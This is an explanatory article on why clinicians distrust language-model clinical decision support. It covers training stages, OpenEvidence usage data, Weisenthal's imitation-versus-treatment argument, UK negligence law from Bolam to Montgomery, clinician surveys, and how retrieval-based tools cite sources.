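# Language models in clinical decision support: why clinicians distrust them and what assurance they need

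## How language models are built and used to support clinical decisions

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about diagnosing or treating a particular patient. For decades it mostly meant alerts, such as a warning that two drugs interact badly. In the past few years, many clinicians have also begun asking questions of large language models, programs that are trained on very large amounts of text and answer in ordinary prose. Much of that text comes from the public internet, and people with no medical training wrote a good part of it. Doctors, developers and regulators disagree about whether clinicians should trust advice from such programs, and on what grounds.

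Language models reach clinicians in two forms. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are trained on broad text and not built for medicine. Specialised clinical tools are built for clinicians and combine a language model with selected medical sources or medical training.

### From alerts to free text

People use the term "clinical decision support" loosely. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document from the FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, lists examples including computerised alerts and reminders, order sets (ready-made bundles of orders for one condition), and reference information relevant to the context.

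*An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) describes the classic kind of system, which matches facts about a patient against a store of medical knowledge. Clinicians and developers write that knowledge together as IF-THEN rules. For example, if a patient takes the blood thinner warfarin and a doctor orders the antibiotic co-trimoxazole, then the system shows a warning about bleeding. *Large language models and conditional rules in clinical decision support systems* divides the work into three stages, each with several rounds: extracting the knowledge, evaluating the rules and validating them in clinical settings. This takes a lot of clinicians' time, but when an alert appears, someone can find the rule that triggered it and check whether that rule is right.

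Rules can help patients. In one intensive care unit that Sutton and colleagues describe, a system prompted nurses to measure blood glucose on a schedule that took account of each patient's earlier readings, and episodes of dangerously low blood sugar became less frequent. But a rule works only on the data it was written for. Another hospital system was meant to ensure that patients who had lost their spleen got the vaccines they need. It looked for the operation in the problem list, a structured field in the record. Of the patients whose records contained the word "splenectomy", 71% had no such entry in that field, so the system missed them even though the operation was mentioned in the text of their records.

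The opposite failure is more common. Clinicians override or ignore roughly 90% of alerts, according to *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support*, usually with good reason, such as the alert being badly timed or irrelevant to the patient. After enough alerts like these, clinicians start to dismiss important ones too, which Sutton and colleagues call alert fatigue.

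A language model can handle the splenectomy sentence. It can process the free text of a record, summarise years of notes and propose diagnoses that would fit them. *A roadmap for medical large language models* presents this as the main difference from rule-based systems. *Generative artificial intelligence in graduate medical education* stresses another difference, which is that language models are interactive. A doctor can describe a patient in her own words, read the answer, and then ask why it left out a disease she had in mind. But nobody wrote a rule for her question, so there is none to look up. This matters legally in the United States, where decision-support software is exempt from regulation as a medical device only if it meets four conditions, one of which is that the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations.

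### How developers make a model

Training usually has three stages. In the first, pretraining, developers split an enormous body of text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It then incurs a penalty of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that did come next. Suppose the text "the usual first drug for type 2 diabetes is" continues with "metformin", treated here as a single token for simplicity. A model that gave "metformin" a probability of 0.5 incurs a penalty of 0.69, while one that gave it 0.01 incurs a penalty of 4.6. An automatic procedure adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to reduce the penalty slightly, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

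This penalty does not depend on whether the text is true, so a forum post with a false claim about vaccines adjusts the numbers in the same way as a trial report. But a program must learn many of the regularities in medical text to predict it well, including which drugs go with which diseases. The results surprised even people who knew the method. Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School got early access to OpenAI's GPT-4 and tried it on the case of a child born with ambiguous genitalia, which might have defeated an experienced endocrinologist. He asked about genetic causes, biochemical pathways, the next tests and what to tell the parents, and the answers were excellent. Nobody had taught the model to practise medicine; it was "just trained to predict the next word", he said in The Harvard Gazette's *Machine healing* (2025). This was one doctor's trial of one case, on a model that is now old,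 but it suggests that next-word prediction can produce more than fluent but empty text.

The second stage is fine-tuning on examples. Developers collect questions or tasks with good responses and train the model to predict those responses, so that it answers requests instead of just continuing the text. Rogoff and Ivashenka (2026) note in *The limits of large language models in clinical practice* that the examples for medical use may come from clinical notes, radiology reports, discharge summaries or patient leaflets.

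In the third stage, people rate the model's answers, typically by picking the better of two answers to the same question. Developers use many such choices to train a second program that gives each answer a score *r*, set up so that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)). They then adjust the language model to write higher-scoring answers. Developers have since added training that needs no raters, using problems whose solutions a program can check, such as mathematics and code. A program can also check answers to exam questions with a fixed key, but not the choice of the best treatment for a frail patient with three illnesses.

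When a clinician asks a question, the model generates one token at a time, adding each to the text before generating the next, until the answer is complete. If she asks for its reasons, it generates those in the same way, and they may not be what produced the answer. Researchers define faithfulness as the degree to which the stated reasons are the ones that produced the answer. An explanation can be persuasive even when its faithfulness is very low.

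Rogoff and Ivashenka, a professor of entrepreneurship and a biotechnology investment specialist, conclude that language models lack medical understanding. Medical understanding here means knowing how diseases and treatments work, knowing the evidence from studies, and being able to apply both to one patient. They argue from how the models work and did not test one.

### What went into the training, and who did the rating

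The companies behind the leading commercial models do not publish how much of their training text is medical literature. Rogoff and Ivashenka can say only that pretraining text "may include" medical literature, guidelines and educational resources.

Even an exact percentage would be of limited use, because public text is not the same as public discourse, which is what non-specialists write and say about health in places such as forums, news and social media. A national treatment guideline on a government website, for example, is public text written by specialists. Developers can also train a model on a favoured source several times, so that a small collection has a large effect, and the later stages of training change the answers again. Professional text is not always sound either. Rogoff and Ivashenka point to outdated recommendations, wrong diagnoses and passages that clinicians copied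 from one note to the next.

Companies disclose about as little about the raters. They sometimes mention that physicians took part, but seldom say what share of the ratings on medical answers came from physicians. This may matter more than the share of medical text, because the ratings determine which of its possible answers a model tends to give. For example, one answer about a child's fever might give the correct dose of paracetamol, while another is warmer and clearer but gives the wrong dose. A paediatrician would reject the second answer. Lay raters, who couldn't spot the error, might prefer it seven times out of ten. The formula above would then put its score ahead by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, and training would push the model towards the wrong dose. Lay raters are good judges of whether a patient could follow an explanation, but they can't judge whether the medicine is right.

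### Two standards for a good answer

When developers choose raters, they also choose a standard for judging advice. They can judge it by whether competent clinicians would accept it as sound (the expert standard) or by how well it fits what people in general say or approve of (the public-discourse standard). Hardly anyone defends the public-discourse standard in medicine, but a developer can apply it without saying so by rewarding the answers that ordinary users like.

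One simple clinical question is whether a healthy woman of 35 should have an antibiotic for a cough with green phlegm that has lasted six days. She has no fever, her breathing is normal and her lungs sound clear.

An answer that meets the expert standard would be roughly that no, this is most likely acute bronchitis, which is usually viral, and antibiotics do little for it and can cause side effects. It would also explain that the colour of the phlegm is a poor guide to whether bacteria are involved, that the cough may last up to three weeks, and that she should come back if she becomes feverish or short of breath. An answer that fits public discourse might be that green phlegm means an infection, so a course of antibiotics should clear it up before it reaches the chest. Many people believe this, and a patient may well be happier with it.

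The two standards agree on many questions, such as whether smoking is harmful. Where they differ, the expert standard is safer but still imperfect, because competent clinicians disagree with each other and change their minds as evidence comes in. Both standards apply to the answer, not to how the model produced it. A model trained on a great deal of public discourse could still give the first answer about the cough, but testing is needed to find out whether it does so reliably.

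### What clinicians ask

Around 2000, researchers observed 103 family physicians and recorded 1,101 questions that came up during patient care; the physicians consulted a computer only ten times. By 2022, online resources could answer 93% of the questions in a study of 31 generalists, but for 32% the search took more than five minutes, which is too long with a patient in the room. Both figures come from Common Sense Family Doctor's *How are clinicians utilizing AI to answer medical questions?* (2026), a family physician's blog post. A language model answers in seconds, which explains much of its appeal. More than 80% of physicians now use AI professionally, most commonly to summarise research and standards of care, according to the American Medical Association's survey report *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*. Bagla and colleagues (2026) found that hospital physicians used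 AI mainly to supplement other decision support and preferred a platform made for medicine.

The largest set of figures concerns one such platform, OpenEvidence. When a clinician asks a question, it looks up medical publications and gives them to a language model to answer from, a technique called retrieval. Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues published an analysis of its use in *JAMA* on 15 October 2026. The analysis covers 952,008 verified US clinicians and about 271 million queries between January 2024 and June 2026, according to *KI im Praxisalltag* (2026), a report by the Austrian medical news site Gesund.at. Harvard Medical School, which led the work, gives rounded figures in its announcement, *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Physicians made up 58.4% of the users. Monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265, and the average number of queries per user rose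 from 18 a month to nearly 40.

The researchers used a language model to sort 38.8 million queries, about a seventh of the total, by purpose and topic.

| Purpose of physicians' queries | Share |
|---|---|
| Treatment and management | 33.1% |
| Information about drugs | 14.1% |
| Diagnosis | 13.9% |

Treatment came up more than twice as often as diagnosis, although diagnosis gets most of the attention in public debate about medical AI. Clinical decisions as a whole accounted for 51.9% of queries. The rest included general medical knowledge, teaching materials and paperwork such as appeals to insurers.

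Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) reports that between 35% and 88% of doctors' questions fell outside their own specialty, depending on the field, with the highest share in emergency medicine. For surgeons, 70% of questions concerned nonsurgical topics. These figures probably overstate how often doctors ask about subjects they don't know well. An emergency physician treats heart attacks and broken wrists in the same shift, so a question classed as cardiology may be ordinary work for her. Still, some of these questions must come from doctors who would struggle to recognise a bad answer. Jeannot (2026), in *OpenEvidence*, sees a higher risk of automation bias in such questions, meaning the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct advice and rejecting the rest.

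Jeannot notes that three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence and that the JAMA Network, which publishes the journal, licenses content to the platform. These ties are less worrying for a count of queries, whose raw data only the company could supply, than they would be for an assessment of the answers' quality. Patel and colleagues did not assess whether the answers were correct, whether clinicians acted on them or what happened to the patients, and they could not distinguish questions asked during a consultation from reading done beforehand. The accompanying editorial, which Common Sense Family Doctor quotes, says that returning users suggest perceived value but that "engagement is not evidence of patient benefit".

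Clinicians can also change how they use these tools as they get used to them, which query counts do not measure. Ben Long, a doctor in Mississippi who calls himself an AI sceptic, told The New York Times in 2026 that he started by looking up facts and now treats OpenEvidence as "a consultant, a thought partner".

### Why the studies trail the models

Published evaluations of answer quality poorly match this pattern of use. Jeannot notes that most of them test diagnosis or exam questions, so the reliability of these tools for choosing a treatment or dose remains largely unknown.

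The evaluations are also late. Researchers need months to run a study and journals need more months to review it, while companies replace their models several times in between. The research behind Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows* came out in the journal *Science* in spring 2026. It tested o1-preview, which OpenAI had released in September 2024. Even the *JAMA* figures, which are very fresh by the standards of medical publishing, stop in June 2026. In September OpenEvidence brought out three new production models, and its Darwin model became the first to answer every question correctly on MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions, as Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reported. (A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or cases used to score and compare models.)

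The delay is a reason for caution about good results as well as bad ones. A newer model will often have fixed the old one's failures, but it is a different system and may fail on cases that the old one got right. Findings about people, such as how readily a tired doctor accepts a confident answer, probably stay valid longer than findings about models. A result is of little use without the name of the model and the date of the test.

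A hospital can test a system without waiting for published studies by running a silent trial. The system processes live cases, but the treating staff do not see its output, and the hospital compares the system's answers with its clinicians' decisions. This tests the version that the hospital would use. At least until the supplier changes the model, the results can form part of the system's assurance, meaning the evidence and continuing checks that justify relying on it for a stated use.

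## The case that clinical advice must rest on medical understanding

A silent trial can measure how often a system agrees with the clinicians who treat the same patients. Some critics of medical language models think this is the wrong thing to measure, because sound advice depends on knowing what a treatment would do to a particular patient. They argue that a program that learned which words tend to follow others lacks this knowledge, even if its answers usually match the doctor's.

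Much of this view's appeal comes from unusual patients. For example, a man taking simvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, may need an antibiotic for a chest infection. If his doctor knows that a liver enzyme clears simvastatin from the body and that the antibiotic clarithromycin blocks this enzyme, she can work out that the two drugs together might damage his muscles, even if she has never seen the combination. A doctor who had only memorised what colleagues prescribe for chest infections could miss the danger, even if she had an excellent record with earlier patients.

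Some machines do fail in roughly this way. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, describes studies in which widely used hospital models missed up to two-thirds of critical injuries. Berz, a legal scholar at Oxford, says this often happens because developers train models on past patient records without a firm grasp of physiology, and the models then do badly on patients with very abnormal vital signs. Her article does not cover generative AI, so it gives a reason to check language models for the same weakness but does not show that they have it.

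### Choosing a treatment and copying a choice

Weisenthal (2025) gives the most precise version of this argument in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, distinguishing the problem a patient faces from the one developers train a chatbot to solve.

The patient wants the treatment with the best expected result for her. Let X stand for the facts about her, such as age, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking. T is the treatment, and U (for utility) is how good or bad the eventual result is for her. A policy, written π, is a rule for getting from X to a choice of T. The treatment problem is then:

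choose π to maximise E[U(T, X)]

E means the expected value, the average over all possible results, each weighted by its probability. These must be the probabilities of each result if a doctor gave the drug, which may differ from how often each result occurred among people who took it. For example, people who take their tablets reliably may also smoke less. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning the drug at random.

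Someone who merely copies other clinicians is solving a different problem:

choose π to minimise KL(π, π₀)

Here π₀ is what the other clinicians do, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, with zero meaning they match. U does not appear in this formula, so copying bad practice exactly still gets a perfect score.

Weisenthal's running example is whether to prescribe a statin. The benefit depends on the patient's starting risk, as some invented but realistic numbers show. Suppose a woman has a 10% risk of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years, and trials show that a statin lowers such risks by a quarter. Her risk would fall to 7.5%, a benefit of 2.5 percentage points, so doctors would have to treat 40 people like her for ten years to prevent one event (1 ÷ 0.025 = 40). If her risk were 4%, the statin would lower it by one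 percentage point, and doctors would have to treat 100.

The sum also shows that the drug is worth taking if she thinks ten years of tablets and possible side effects would be less than one-fortieth as bad as a heart attack or stroke. A woman who hardly notices a daily tablet would accept the drug, while another with the same risk who had a miserable time on an earlier drug might refuse it, and both could be right.

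Now suppose we have only a record of what doctors do, and it shows that they prescribe a statin to 70% of patients like her. The best possible imitator recommends it 70% of the time. But the record would show the same 70% whether the drug prevented half of all events or none, as long as doctors believed in it equally. We couldn't work out the 2.5 points or the 40 people from it. Weisenthal imagines a medical community that prescribes statins based on cholesterol levels alone. Someone who copied it would never take account of whether patients went on to have heart attacks.

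### What a chatbot learns to maximise

Pretraining is imitation in this sense, except that the model copies text instead of treatment decisions. Minimising KL comes to the same thing as making the observed data as probable as possible, which is what the penalty on each next word does. The later stage, in which people rate answers, adds a second aim. Weisenthal combines the two like this, with Q for the question and A for the answer:

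choose π to maximise E[S(A, Q)] − λ · d(π, imitation)

S is the user's satisfaction with the answer. The second term penalises drifting too far from the model that imitates text, and developers set its weight, λ. The treatment problem also involves maximising something, but that quantity, U, measures how a patient fared.

A model's answer to the statin question would depend on how it was trained. If most of the relevant training text consisted of online discussions of side effects, the model would tend to stress side effects. If the text came mostly from physiology textbooks, it would explain how statins work, and if it came mostly from guidelines, it would repeat them. If the people who rated its answers were keen on healthy living, it would lean towards diet and exercise, though the woman's chance of a heart attack would be the same in every case. Weisenthal also cites a study in which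 a model's medical recommendations changed when the question was put from an insurance agent's perspective rather than a clinician's, although the best treatment for a patient doesn't depend on who is asking.

Weisenthal thinks training models on patient outcomes is the right aim, but a very distant one. Chatbot developers can try out different answers on users and keep the ones that work, and a chess program can play millions of games against itself, but researchers may assign statins at random only in a trial with strict oversight. The alternative is to use hospital records, which can mislead. Suppose that 6% of the people who took statins had a heart attack or stroke, against 10% of those who did not. Statins would appear to cut the risk by 40%, but some of the gap may exist because the first group was richer or smoked less. Researchers can adjust for the differences they have recorded,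 but they cannot tell from the data alone whether they have missed one.

Training a model to imitate doctors' notes would not solve the problem either, because the model would repeat the doctors' mistakes while writing like a doctor. Weisenthal calls the result "a facade" and considers the gap between how such a system sounds and what it does especially dangerous in medicine.

### How courts judge medical advice

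British courts have used the expert standard to decide whether medical advice is acceptable, a practice that goes back to the Queen's Bench Division's *Bolam Versus Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). John Bolam, a salesman with depression, had electroconvulsive therapy in 1954 without a relaxant drug, and the convulsions dislocated both his hips and fractured his pelvis. Competent doctors disagreed about whether to use relaxants. The hospital won after the judge, McNair, told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. McNair explained that in ordinary cases they could judge conduct by "the man on the top of a Clapham omnibus", an old legal phrase for the ordinary person, but that such a person lacks the medical skill needed to judge a doctor.

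This rules out the public-discourse standard for questions of medical skill. It does not require doctors to agree, since a minority practice can still be responsible. But McNair added that a doctor could not "pig-headedly" carry on with a technique that informed medical opinion had come to reject, and gave the example of a surgeon who does not believe in anaesthetics.

On its own, the Bolam test comes close to rewarding imitation, because a doctor can defend himself by showing that enough respectable colleagues do the same. The House of Lords addressed this weakness in 1997 in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*. *Does doctor know best?* recounts that a two-year-old boy in hospital with croup had a cardiac arrest after doctors failed to come when nurses called them. Experts disagreed about whether a doctor who had come should have put a tube into his airway. The trial judge thought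 the court could not replace the experts' opinion with its own, even if theirs seemed illogical. The Lords held that a court may examine whether expert opinion has a logical basis. According to Berz, Lord Browne-Wilkinson said that where a practice carries risks and benefits, the experts' view is reasonable only if they have weighed them. The defendant still won, because the Lords found that the expert opinion in the doctors' favour had a logical basis.

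Bolitho therefore requires something like Weisenthal's first formula. Evidence that 70% of doctors prescribe a drug is useful, but someone must be able to explain why the benefit outweighs the harm. Berz similarly argues that doctors should not be obliged to use an AI system merely because statistics show that it diagnoses better than the average doctor. That duty would arise only once an institution had validated the system and doctors had enough information about it to judge it for themselves.

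The cases give less support to the stronger claim that whoever gives the advice must personally understand it. A junior doctor who follows a sound protocol by rote has met the standard, even if she could not explain the physiology behind it. Someone has to understand that physiology, but it can be the people who wrote the protocol.

### Where the patient's view counts

The UK Supreme Court limited the expert standard in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, was expecting a large baby in 1999. Diabetic mothers had a 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia, an emergency in which the baby's shoulders cannot pass through the pelvis. Her obstetrician accepted that this risk was high but did not mention it, because grave harm to the baby was much rarer. Such an emergency carried about a 0.2% risk of temporary or lasting damage to the nerves of the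 arm, and the risk of cerebral palsy or death from a trapped umbilical cord was below 0.1%. The obstetrician also said that if she told diabetic women about the risk, they would all ask for a caesarean section, which she believed was not in mothers' interests. During the birth, the baby's shoulder got stuck and he was deprived of oxygen for up to 12 minutes. He was born with cerebral palsy.

Some medical experts supported the obstetrician's silence, and the lower courts applied the Bolam test and found for the health board. The UK Supreme Court disagreed. Identifying a treatment's risks is a matter of professional skill, but the patient is entitled to decide which risks to take, and her reasons need not be medical. A doctor must take reasonable care to tell her about any material risk and any reasonable alternative. A risk is material if a reasonable person in her position would be likely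 to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows, or should know, that this patient would.

The judges added that percentages alone cannot determine whether a risk is material. They cited an Australian case in which a patient who was already blind in one eye faced a risk of blindness in the other.

In Weisenthal's terms, the obstetrician knew the probabilities and supplied the utility herself. She understood the medicine well enough to estimate the danger, but her advice was still bad, so good advice must require more than medical understanding.

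A later UK Supreme Court case, *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), concerned which treatments a doctor must discuss with a patient. The family of a man who died of a heart condition argued that his cardiologist should have told him about anti-inflammatory drugs as an option. She had not thought them appropriate because he was not in pain and had no clear diagnosis, and a responsible body of medical opinion supported her. The court ruled that she did not have to mention them. It gave the example of a doctor who judges that four of ten possible treatments are reasonable. If responsible medical opinion supports that judgement, she must explain the advantages and risks of those four, and of doing nothing if that is also reasonable, but she need not mention the other six.

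If clinical advice must rest on medical understanding, lay opinion should not affect which treatments a language model lists as reasonable or how likely it rates each to work. Lay opinion has a proper role in choosing among those treatments, but the opinion that counts is the patient's, which may be very different from the average preference of the people who rated the model's answers.

Public discourse can still legitimately inform clinical advice by showing what patients worry about. We can't reliably estimate how often statins cause muscle pain from thousands of forum posts, but the posts are good evidence that people worry about it. A model that has learned this could remind a hurried doctor to raise the subject. The first half of the Supreme Court's test depends on what a reasonable person in the patient's position would care about, which doctors can be bad at guessing.

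### What clinicians say they distrust

Surveys show plenty of distrust of language models among clinicians, but much of it has causes other than the models' lack of medical understanding.

Epocrates, which makes a reference app for clinicians, reported in its *Survey* (2026) that 82% of 519 clinicians cited lack of trust as a problem with AI. Among those using it, the figure was 89%. Three in four worried about accuracy, and 45% about liability and uncertain regulation. Many also complained about a lack of transparency, and users mentioned invented facts, inconsistent performance and errors in documentation.

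These numbers may overstate distrust, since people can call lack of trust a problem and still have some confidence in a tool. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 intensive care and emergency staff at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta in early 2025 for *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*. Of the 22 who had used AI in their clinical work, 17 were at least moderately confident in its recommendations. The questions covered AI decision support in general, not language models specifically.

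The Emory staff trusted AI less as patients got sicker. Three-quarters would trust it for a stable patient, 47% for one who was deteriorating, and 44% for either a critically ill patient in intensive care or an emergency patient whose problem was still unidentified. The pattern was weaker among the gynaecological cancer specialists surveyed in *Physicians’ acceptance of large language model–based clinical decision support tools*, published in July 2026. They rated support for routine cases higher than support for complex ones, with median scores of 6 and 5. They expected language models to improve their decisions (6), but their general trust in the recommendations was only moderate (4).

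This fits the argument from unusual patients, because pattern-matching should fail most often where cases are complex or unclear. It also fits the simpler explanation that mistakes do more harm when the patient is very ill. A sensible doctor would demand more of any tool used for such patients, whether or not it understood medicine.

The separate complaints call for different remedies:

- **Errors.** Clinicians want fewer wrong answers. Medical understanding might provide them, but a model that made fewer mistakes for some other reason would satisfy the same complaint.
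- **Sources.** In the epocrates findings, the difficulty is that clinicians often cannot see where a summary came from, especially when it covers a large body of evidence. None of the clinicians quoted there objects that models learned from what the public writes. At Emory, seven of the 11 staff whom Darla and colleagues interviewed preferred recommendations with links to the evidence.
- **Liability.** One respondent to the epocrates survey wanted to know who would be to blame if a patient came to harm because of AI. A model with perfect understanding would leave that question open.
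- **Workload.** Ten of the 11 Emory interviewees preferred alerts that let them opt in to a recommendation. They wanted less disruption, which is a matter of design.

In another Emory result, 45 of the 57 staff agreed that understanding AI outputs increases trust. This refers to the clinician's understanding of the output. A model without any understanding of its own could still produce advice that a doctor can follow and check.

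Links to sources are also a weaker safeguard than they seem. *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, published in March 2026, found that physicians' satisfaction with answers, including some from OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, did not correlate with the quality of the citations.

Some doctors handle their doubts by thinking first and asking the model afterwards. General practice trainees in Germany described this in interviews for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (November 2026). One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." The trainees used language models for a second opinion or to find diagnoses they had not considered.

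### How doctors judge colleagues who use AI

Clinicians who distrust the tool can also come to distrust a colleague who uses it. Yang, Dai and colleagues, in *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, tested this in August and September 2024 with 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins. Each participant read one of three randomly assigned versions of a short story in which a physician assesses a patient with diabetes and recommends a new drug. The physician used no AI in one version, used generative AI as the main aid to the decision in another, and used it as an extra check in the third. The recommendation was the same in all three.

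| Average rating of the physician | No AI | AI as a check | AI as main aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical skill (out of 7) | 5.93 | 4.99 | 3.79 |
| Competence (out of 7) | 5.99 | 4.94 | 3.71 |
| Healthcare experience (out of 5) | 4.48 | 3.72 | 3.08 |

The drop of more than two points in clinical skill ratings is large, and half of that score came from a question about whether the recommendation itself was appropriate. Participants seem to have rated the same advice lower because of how the physician reached it. Yet they rated generative AI as somewhat useful for making accurate assessments (4.30 out of 7), and a version customised for their own hospital as more useful (4.96).

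The result may mean that doctors value understanding for its own sake and suspect that a colleague who relies on AI has less of it. But the experiment didn't test how they would judge a physician who called a specialist or looked the question up in a textbook. Yang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who asked for any kind of advice seemed less competent to others, so part of the penalty may come from seeking advice rather than from using AI. The participants were volunteers from one health system who judged one routine case, before AI was as common in medicine as it is now. The experiment is better evidence of why a doctor might hide her use of AI than of whether the AI's advice is good.

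### Clinicians imitate too

Doctors also learn by copying. A trainee prescribes the statin her consultant prefers long before reading a trial of it. Weisenthal accepts that some imitation is important in medicine because departing from standard practice can cause problems, and that copying may pass on evidence if the people copied used it. If the doctors behind that 70% had each done the calculation properly and asked their patients what they wanted, their record would be a decent guide.

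Doctors also have a way to correct what they copied. When a patient comes back with muscle pain, or a new trial overturns an old habit, the doctor changes her practice. A chatbot can adapt within a conversation, but Weisenthal notes that nothing it picks up there changes the model unless its developers retrain it. Still, a doctor's experience is unreliable evidence, because she sees only her own patients and cannot know how they would have done on another drug. Weisenthal suggests that doctors cope as well as they do because they know something about how diseases work. That is plausible, but he offers no test of it.

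A stronger objection is that the training text contains medical science. *Artificial Authority*, published in January 2026, grants that language models do not reason from first principles or clinical experience, but notes that they train on vast collections of medical writing. Trial reports, unlike records of what doctors prescribe, describe what happened when researchers intervened. A model that has learned from such reports that statins cut heart attacks and strokes by about a quarter has acquired the kind of probability that the treatment problem requires, at second hand, as most doctors did. A model can also learn which enzyme clears simvastatin, since every pharmacology textbook covers it.

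Weisenthal's argument is weakest where someone has already written down a drug's benefit. His proof that copying decisions cannot reveal the benefit is sound, but it does not apply to copying text that states it. He allows that a chatbot could look up a guideline and apply it to a patient's risk score, but objects that this is indirect, like asking a chatbot to guess the average blood pressure of the people in a room when you could measure it. Yet he also says that the treatment problem is "essentially intractable for most cases" and that doctors rely on shortcuts, such as a guideline that recommends statins above a 10% risk. If doctors cannot find the answer directly either, their estimates should be compared with the chatbot's, and he concedes that the chatbot's guess might be better than a person's.

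His account of training is also out of date. It covers imitation and user satisfaction but leaves out more recent training on problems whose answers a program can check, which rewards correct calculation. He wrote that a chatbot may tell someone whether to take a statin but "does not perform the accompanying risk benefit calculations". A current model can do that arithmetic if given the numbers.

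He is still right that none of the usual training stages rewards a model for how patients fare. The model may use the right risk figure and ask the woman how she feels about tablets, but training does not guarantee either. That is a reason to demand evidence about a model's advice, but not to conclude that the advice cannot be trusted.

The position is also easier to defend if it does not require the model itself to have the understanding. Doctors use some treatments whose mechanism nobody knows. Following Bolitho, they can reasonably insist that qualified people have weighed the risks and benefits and that the advice can be traced to their reasoning. A language model might meet that demand for a common question with a good guideline, but the demand is much harder to meet where there is little evidence. Weisenthal's example is young, otherwise healthy people with high cholesterol, for whom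 good data on statins may be lacking. In such cases a doctor has to reason from how the disease works and from patients she has seen, and a model that could only repeat what others had written would be most likely to go wrong. Testers could use such a case to check for this failure. The recommendation should change when they change one medically decisive fact, but not when they change only who is asking.

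## The case for tying models to the medical literature

One way to make a model's advice traceable to qualified people is to have it answer from documents they wrote. Supporters of this approach think the main problem with general-purpose models is their mixed training text, because nobody can tell which part of it led to a particular answer. If developers used guidelines, peer-reviewed studies and expert summaries instead, the model would have better material to work from, and a doctor could look up the source of each claim.

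The other argument is that a model can't learn about a guideline that changed after its training ended, whereas a publisher can add the new version to a searchable collection the same day. Palmer (2026), in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*, reports that companies pitch specialised clinical tools as a remedy for hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up.

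Developers seldom train a model on medical literature alone, because that literature is tiny compared with the trillions of tokens that leading models train on. They usually keep a model trained on broad text and use retrieval to give it medical documents when someone asks a question.

### From question to citation

Retrieval has four steps, and an answer can go wrong at any of them. Suppose a doctor wants to know how much apixaban, a blood thinner, to give an 82-year-old man who weighs 58 kg. He has healthy kidneys and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes. The usual dose is 5 mg twice a day. The US prescribing information recommends half that for patients with atrial fibrillation who meet at least two of three criteria: being 80 or older, weighing 60 kg or less, and having a blood creatinine of at least 1.5 mg/dL, which suggests poor kidney function. This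 man meets the first two, so he should get 2.5 mg twice a day.

The system first searches its collection for passages that might help. Many systems do this by turning the question and every passage into lists of numbers, *q* and *d*, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then compare the lists, often with this formula:

similarity = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

The similarity score is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. If the dosing rule isn't in the collection, no search will find it. A passage about apixaban for blood clots in the leg may also score almost as high as the right one because most of the words are the same, even though doctors don't reduce the dose for age and weight in that condition.

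A search can turn up hundreds of passages, so the system selects a few to give the model. It might keep a review article that mentions the usual 5 mg and drop the table that lists the exceptions. Eric Oermann, who directs a health AI laboratory at NYU Langone Health in New York, told Palmer that retrieval systems can pick the wrong references.

The model then writes its answer with the chosen passages added to its input, so it works from P(answer | question, passages) instead of P(answer | question). The right passage makes the right dose far more probable. But retrieval doesn't change the model's internal numbers, so what it learned from public text remains, and the model may fail to account for the man's weight even when the rule is in its input.

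Finally, systems add citations, either by having the model insert them as it writes or by matching sentences to documents afterwards. With both methods, a citation can point to a real, recent document about apixaban that doesn't support the dose it is cited for.

Small failure rates add up over four steps. If each step succeeded 97% of the time, independently of the others, all four would succeed only 89% of the time (0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89). The 97% figure is invented, and many failures would be harmless, but even excellent source documents don't guarantee a good answer.

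### The products

OpenEvidence is free for verified US clinicians and makes money from advertising. Its content partners include the JAMA Network, the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Cochrane (which reviews trials) and the NCCN (which writes cancer guidelines), according to Pharmacy Times' *AI and Drug Information* (2026).

UpToDate Expert AI, from Wolters Kluwer Health, costs an individual subscriber about $699 a year. It is built on UpToDate, a reference work in which medical experts summarise the evidence by topic, so editors have done much of the selecting before anyone asks a question. Mayo Clinic Platform, part of the American hospital group, followed with its own tool in November 2026.

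### A head-to-head test

If good sources made the difference, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI should beat general-purpose models on medical questions. Vishwanath and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 12 June 2026) compared them with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and found that the general-purpose models did better on medical benchmarks.

The study used 500 exam questions from MedQA and 500 items from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with scoring criteria that physicians helped write. It also used 100 real queries that clinicians had typed into NYU Langone's internal version of GPT during routine care. For these queries, it included Google's AI search summaries as well. Twelve US clinicians rated the answers without knowing which system had produced them. Three of them scored each answer from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity,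 producing 1,800 sets of ratings.

The general models could search the web during the test, so the test compared selected medical sources with open ones, rather than models with and without documents.

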